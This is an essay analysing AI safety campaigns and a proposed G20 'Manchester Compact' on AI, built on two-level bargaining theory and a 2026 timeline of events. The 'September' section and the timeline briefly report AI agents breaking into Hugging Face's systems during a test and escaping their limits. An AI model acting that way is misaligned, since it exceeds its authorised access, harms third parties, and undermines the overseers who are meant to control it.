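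Supporters of protest reply that quiet victories do not last. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, and the European Union has delayed parts of its AI Act. The industry's supporters launched a network of political funds in August 2025 with more than $100 million, and a few experts with good arguments cannot match that. Felix De Simone of PauseAI US says climate campaigners learned not to trust the industry they wanted to regulate, and he thinks AI safety researchers have not yet learned this.

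Some campaigners draw the same lesson from SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have required safety plans, yearly outside audits and a way to shut a model down. Its supporters considered it moderate, but AI companies opposed it and Governor Newsom vetoed it. These campaigners conclude that they gain nothing by asking for little, and should make a pause politically thinkable so that something like SB 1047 becomes the compromise. The argument has some force, but California passed a milder law on frontier AI a year later without any mass movement, so asking for less did eventually produce a binding rule.

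The Gemini campaign combined both approaches, and its most useful result, the names of the testers, came when a reporter put parliamentarians' questions to the company. Miller hopes for something bigger and takes encouragement from the British campaign against the slave trade, which combined lobbying in Parliament with growing popular support. Transformer points out that the anti-slave-trade committee formed in 1787 and Parliament banned the trade only in 1807, twenty years later. Campaigners who expect AI to match human abilities within a few years think they have less time than that.

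## Britain's proposed international agreement on AI, November 2026

Campaigners want governments to agree on limits that none of them would accept alone. On 30 November 2026 Andy Burnham, Britain's prime minister, told a committee of MPs that he would seek an international agreement to keep AI under human control. He did not adopt the ban on superintelligence that more than 70 MPs and peers had called for in September. Warnings from inside the AI industry and a cyberattack on a government department probably influenced him more than any campaign did, although the MPs and peers had asked for part of what he promised.

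### What Burnham announced

Burnham's main worry was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors with little or no human involvement. He called for agreement on four "guardrails", which 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out:

- People keep control of AI, notice when it goes wrong and can intervene.
- Developers are open with governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly.
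- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI benefits the public, for example through science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, from the United States in December 2026. Burnham wants G20 leaders to sign a "Manchester Compact" on AI when they meet in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards*. At home, he will chair a new cabinet committee on AI. The government's AI Security Institute will publish proposed standards before G20 leaders meet in Miami in December 2026, and other countries will be able to draw on the institute's expertise.

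The guardrail on public benefit is so general that nobody would oppose it, but the one on human control could be very strict. The institute told Burnham in a letter that "there is no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. If countries took the human control guardrail literally, they would have to forbid any system that its developer could not show to be controllable, which is close to what supporters of a superintelligence ban want. Burnham has not drawn that conclusion. His plan does not aim to stop AI development, according to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan's *العالم أمام نقطة تحول.. بريطانيا تسعى لكبح تطور الذكاء الاصطناعي*.

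A prime minister's promise counts as level 2 on the five-level scale, a public commitment by someone with power. It would reach level 3 if Britain presented a draft agreement to the G20.

### What the compact lacks

The proposal binds no one yet, and few people seem to know what form the compact will take. enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, a Greek summary of a Politico analysis, reports that Burnham will probably avoid any substantive move in Miami and start private talks instead. Even a signed compact might be voluntary, like the AI principles the G20 adopted in 2019, which were explicitly non-binding. *The G20's Quiet Rebuttal to the AI Arms Race* (Turobov, 2025) found that 71 official G20 documents from 2016 to 2024 never described AI as a race or a rivalry. Turobov counts this as an achievement, but companies and countries were racing throughout those years, so the cooperative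 language evidently required little of them.

Narendra Modi, India's prime minister, suggested a worldwide compact on AI before Burnham did, at the G20 summit in November 2025. It would include human oversight and a ban on using AI for deepfakes, crime and terrorism (Mohan, 2025, *India's message clear, trade should be trusted*).

Britain also cannot independently check whether companies comply. The AI Security Institute tests models before release under voluntary agreements, and most of the companies are American. In September the institute wrote that Anthropic had said no organisation outside the United States had access to its Mythos 5.1 model. The White House had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until American officials had reviewed them. By mid-October the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini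 4 Argon. But when reporters asked Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, whether the access would last, he said that anyone "reliant on someone else's technology" had to be realistic about how permanent any outcome was (The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*).

A law could reduce this dependence. Stuart Harvey, who runs the data company Datactic, told ITPro that Britain should consider making transparency a condition of operating in the country. The government has instead decided to seek international agreement before introducing dedicated AI legislation, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Narayan said in the autumn that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He argued that copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model in Britain. A lawyer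 quoted in Breese's *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (2026) thought this was overstated, since a developer who copies material without a licence risks a civil suit but not a ban on training.

The American government opposes the idea. On 1 September a White House official said that Washington would press G20 members not to create new bodies to oversee AI (Stan, 2026, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*). Two weeks later Trump posted that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". The G20 can act without the United States. It issued a declaration at its 2025 summit in Johannesburg, although the United States stayed away and declined to join the declaration, according to the Atlantic Council's *The G20 is moving forward on global AI governance*. But a compact on frontier AI without the United States would not cover most of the leading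 companies, which are based there.

### Bargaining abroad and at home

The political scientist Robert Putnam described Burnham's problem in *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988). In his account, a leader bargains at two tables at once. Other leaders sit at the international table, and the legislators, officials, companies and voters whose support the leader needs sit at the domestic one. The two are connected in four steps:

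1. Leaders work out which agreements their own side would accept. Putnam calls this range of agreements the "win-set". Acceptance may mean a formal vote, or just the cooperation of the people who would have to carry the agreement out.
2. Leaders can make a lasting deal only where their win-sets overlap.
3. Domestic opinion changes the size of a win-set. If people at home fear what will happen without a deal, they will accept more kinds of deal, and the range widens. If they come to resent a particular concession, it narrows.
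4. After signing, each leader has to deliver. A leader who signs in good faith may still fail to get the agreement through at home. Other governments will hesitate to sign if they expect this.

Putnam's main example was a 1978 summit in Bonn, where West Germany agreed to stimulate its economy and the United States agreed to free its oil prices. Some officials in each government already wanted their country's side of the deal and used foreign pressure to win the argument at home. International talks and domestic campaigns can therefore strengthen each other.

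Possible agreements on AI can be placed on a scale from 0, which changes nothing, to 10, which halts frontier development worldwide. The limits below are invented to show how the bargaining works.

| Country | Weakest deal its domestic side would accept | Strictest deal its domestic side would accept |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | 3 | 8 |
| United States | 0 | 2 |
| China | 0 | 4 |

No deal suits all three countries, although the United States and China could agree on anything from 0 to 2, and Britain and China on 3 to 4. If public opinion raised the American limit from 2 to 4, all three could sign. If British campaigners persuaded MPs to reject anything below 5, Britain could not reach a deal with either of the others. Pressure in the most reluctant country makes an agreement more likely, but in a country that is already willing it can prevent one.

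Firmness at home can still help a negotiator. With the American limit at 4, British MPs who insisted on 4 might get a stricter deal than MPs who would settle for 3. This works only if the other governments want Britain's signature enough to accept stricter terms. As host of the summit, Burnham also has a strong reason to accept a weak text, so Britain's real lower limit is probably close to 0.

### Britain, the United States and China

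American opinion has moved the way campaigners want. Most Americans think AI is advancing too quickly, and the Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November. These changes may widen the range of deals Congress would accept. But Putnam pointed out that a leader can refuse a deal even if the domestic side would approve it, and Trump will still be president when the leaders meet in Manchester. A formal treaty would also need 67 votes in the Senate, 11 more than the Democrats will have.

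Trump has accepted international talks on AI. After he met China's president, Xi Jinping, the United States announced on 25 September a channel for discussing AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" between the two countries, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Trump seems to object less to talking about the danger than to bodies that could constrain American companies. The dialogue is good news for anyone who fears an uncontrolled race, but it leaves less for a British mediator to do.

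China's leaders face no competitive elections, so public campaigns can do much less to widen the range of deals they would accept. Scientists and officials probably have more influence there. American policy may narrow that range. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who wants a slower pace of AI development, has also pushed for a new measure to limit China's access to chips, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026). Beijing could easily conclude that Americans want China to slow down more than they want everyone to slow down.

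Burnham has more freedom at home than either of the other leaders. His party won a large majority in 2024 on a manifesto that promised binding AI regulation, and polls show strong support for such regulation. His difficulty is abroad, where leaders whose voters care most about prices have little to gain by confronting Washington over AI. In a speech to the Lord Mayor's Banquet on 16 November, he said that every president and prime minister he had met in office had called the cost of living their most important political issue (Burnham (2026), in *PM speech at the Lord Mayor's Banquet*).

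Burnham's model is the G20's response to the 2008 financial crisis, in which small working groups agreed on principles that each country then applied for itself. But in 2008 banks were failing in many countries at once, so governments strongly feared reaching no agreement. AI has not yet done comparable damage. In September Burnham announced an AI defence partnership with the United States (Stan (2026), in *'Rise to this moment'*) while offering Britain as an "honest broker" for a global deal (Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*). Chinese officials may doubt that a broker allied with the United States is neutral.

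British officials have started discussing a "coalition of the willing", in which middle-sized powers agree among themselves first. One person close to the discussions told Politico that success would be a huge victory for those countries.

### What moved Burnham, by date

Burnham became prime minister in July, and the possible causes of his change of mind came in two clusters.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What Burnham did |
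|---|---|---|
| July | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face's systems during a test | Takes office |
| 8 to 12 September | Alex Sobel's bill; warnings from Anthropic researchers; the letter from MPs and peers; Amodei's call for a slower pace | Acknowledges "risks to national security" in the Commons on the 9th |
| Mid-September | King Charles gathers technology executives in Scotland | Promises at the United Nations on the 22nd to put AI at the heart of the G20 presidency |
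| 18 November | A Commons committee publishes a report | |
| Late November | The cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions; the AI Security Institute's letter | Speaks to Amodei and Demis Hassabis on the 28th and announces the compact on the 30th |

The table shows that the attack and the institute's letter did not produce the plan. Two months earlier, at the United Nations, Burnham had already promised to seek global principles and standards to ensure transparency and access, according to ABC Color's *Burnham anuncia una alianza de IA con EEUU para proteger "infraestructuras críticas"* (2026). Those ideas resemble the guardrails on openness and independent checks. In November he added the warning about losing control, the cabinet committee and a sense of urgency.

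#### September

The break-in at Hugging Face was the most dramatic of the summer's incidents. METR, a research group that tests AI models, investigated it and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. The break-in gave people a concrete example of AI agents escaping their limits and made later warnings from insiders easier to believe. Reports of agents targeting government websites in the United States and Canada came after the September speech at the United Nations, so they cannot explain the speech, but they may have added to the pressure in November.

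On 9 September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI sincerely think it could wipe out humanity before 2030. His colleague Evan Hubinger, who stayed, put the chance that AI would kill everyone within ten years above 10%. Burnham faced questions about AI's dangers in the Commons the same day, including one from Ed Davey, the Liberal Democrat leader, about a report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from British testers. Darren Jones, a former Cabinet Office minister, wrote to Burnham and to the heads of the United Nations and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, calling for a treaty on the "regulated and safe development of superintelligence" (LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*). Burnham's eventual plan is closer to Jones's idea than to Sobel's ban.

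Amodei published his call for a slower pace three days later, and the King's meeting followed within the week. At the United Nations, Burnham said everyone had heard the warnings, and he presented his G20 promise as the next step after the King's meeting. This is his own account of his reasons, and it may understate the influence of rebellious backbenchers, whom a prime minister would be less likely to mention than the King.

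#### November

Reporters mostly credit the attack and the letter for Burnham's change of tone. The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* collects several views. The *Financial Times* wrote that AI had seemed "largely peripheral" to him in July, but that he had now pledged to take personal charge of Britain's defence against its risks. Tom Ough of UnHerd thought it took the attack and the letter to get him "truly exercised".

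The attack and the institute's letter support different parts of the plan. The attack forced the department to take some services offline, and Burnham said that AI tools had enabled it, though investigators had not established who was responsible. Such misuse of AI would justify better cyber defences even if AI never escapes control. In its letter, the institute wrote that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee them, though it admitted that its writers "remain highly uncertain". Burnham repeated the institute's conclusion to the MPs almost word for word. The attack probably explains why he acted that week, while most of what he said about losing control can be explained by the letter.

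Safety experts helped shape the institute, which Britain founded in 2023. Its annual budget is now about eight times that of its American counterpart, according to Associated Press (2026). Burnham therefore had government scientists who could advise him.

He also spoke to the AI executives Amodei and Hassabis two days before the announcement and planned to call Sam Altman. Amodei had just published a second essay proposing risk assessments, audits and independent evaluators. Companies that help to design a compact may steer it towards rules they already follow. The Dumfries House Principles, which the King launched with AI executives on 4 December, show how mild such a text can be. They ask developers to share "a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms" and are not meant to shape regulation.

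### What the public contributed

The best evidence for the campaign's influence is that on 11 September the 70 MPs and peers specifically asked Burnham to use the G20 presidency to seek an international agreement, and eleven days later he promised to do so. ControlAI had also briefed his office. But the presidency was coming to Britain anyway, and the United States had already made AI a focus of its own presidency, so AI was an obvious theme for Burnham to choose. He has not publicly credited the letter, and none of the verdicts in The Week mentions it. The campaign may have brought him the idea, but he could easily have got it elsewhere.

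The Commons committee's report is less likely to have influenced the proposal. It appeared twelve days before the announcement, but the plan to use the G20 was already two months old.

Ordinary people mattered more as an audience than as campaigners. Burnham told MPs it was "unbelievable" how quickly AI had grown in salience since July. Andrew McDonald of Politico wrote that Downing Street felt it needed to "show that it has a grip" as frightening stories about AI became more prominent. Breese credits Coxon's resignation with bringing superintelligence into "widespread public consciousness". Insiders and accidents seem to have alarmed the public, and the prospect of alarmed voters made it harder for the prime minister to treat AI as a side issue. No account of his decision mentions a march, a hunger strike or a flood of constituents' letters.

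Politico's analysis adds that MPs who knew more about technology scorned Burnham's remark in their WhatsApp chats. Some of them had evidently taken AI seriously for longer than he had. ControlAI had spent almost two years briefing parliamentarians and may have influenced these MPs, but many of them could have learned about AI without its help.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

A year earlier, in October 2025, the Future of Life Institute had made a worldwide appeal in a 30-word statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public firmly supports it. More than 100,000 people had signed the statement by the end of 2025.

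The signatories were chosen to be a surprising mix. They included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Prince Harry and Meghan, the conservative commentators Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, evangelical leaders, the former American national security adviser Susan Rice and the former Irish president Mary Robinson (Castanet's *Prince Harry, Meghan join call for ban on development of AI 'superintelligence'*). A public list like this is a sensible way to create common knowledge. A conservative who sees that people he trusts have signed beside people he distrusts learns that the concern crosses party lines, and that everyone else can see this too.

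But 100,000 signatures is about one person in 80,000 worldwide, and the people whose expectations of one another drive the race had not signed. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, wrote to the heads of the main American AI companies but did not expect them to sign, because they felt "an irresistible pressure to keep going". The best-known political figures who signed had left office. The statement showed the companies that many respected people wanted a halt, but gave none of them a reason to expect its rivals to stop.

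The statement has had a few traceable effects. Bloomington's council drew on it for its resolution and, apparently, its vetoed ordinance. In December 2025 a Labour writer who had signed an open letter for a prohibition, apparently this one, argued in LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* that Britain should lead negotiations on an international ban and put one in its own AI bill. Burnham later took up the idea of British leadership but left out the ban. Tegmark had hoped to stigmatise the race until the American government stepped in, but the government has not done so. The statement is at level 1 and has had some influence on proposals at level 3.

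### If one country holds back

Critics of national limits argue that they only move development elsewhere. Britain has had a similar problem with copyright. Getty Images, a picture agency, sued Stability AI for training an image generator on its photographs, but dropped that claim because it had no evidence that the training had taken place in Britain. A British ban on training frontier models would likewise not cover training abroad, but Britain would give up little by adopting one, since most frontier development already happens elsewhere.

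Burnham's answer is to bind many countries together, but a similar objection applies to a group of countries. A compact without the United States would leave the leading American companies free, and one without China would make Americans fear falling behind. However, the G20's other members produce roughly two-fifths of the world's output, compared with about 3% for Britain alone. If they required outside testing before a model went on sale, a company that trained its models elsewhere would still have to comply or give up those customers. The Montreal Protocol worked partly through similar pressure on trade. But some of those governments would want the newest models more than the tests, and a company could withdraw from one country to show the others what they would lose by insisting on testing.

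Development can also only move to places that have enough advanced chips. Very few companies can make the machines that produce those chips, and the most important is ASML in the Netherlands. Countries in that supply chain could limit where development moves, but the Dutch are already resisting tighter American controls on sales to China, so they may not agree to broader ones.

A compact could instead take effect only once the United States and China had joined, so no country would have to fear holding back alone. But a single refusal can leave such an agreement inactive for decades. The 1996 nuclear test ban treaty has still not entered into force because some of the countries that must ratify it have not done so.

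The objection applies much less to the duties to disclose risks and report incidents. A company gives its rivals little advantage by telling a government that one of its agents escaped, and starting in January 2027, New York will require large developers to report serious incidents. These duties would not slow the race by themselves, but they would make it harder to hide a dangerous lead. A future American government could also accept them more easily than the rest of Burnham's plan.
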